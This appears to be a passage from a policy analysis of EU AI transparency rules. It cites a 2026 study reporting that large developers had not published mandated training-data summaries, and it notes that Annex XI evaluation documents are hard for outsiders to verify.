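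A related EU rule offers some early evidence on compliance. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, using an official template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. The researchers found only a few summaries to review, mostly from open-source developers, and judged four out of five adequate. If small teams can write an adequate summary, a lack of staff is unlikely to explain why the large companies have not published theirs.

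Outsiders could notice that those summaries were missing because the summaries are supposed to be public. They can't check the evaluation documents under Annex XI in the same way, because developers must provide them only when an authority asks. A customer reading the published score would probably not find out if a developer had described its tests poorly or the authorities had never asked for the documents.
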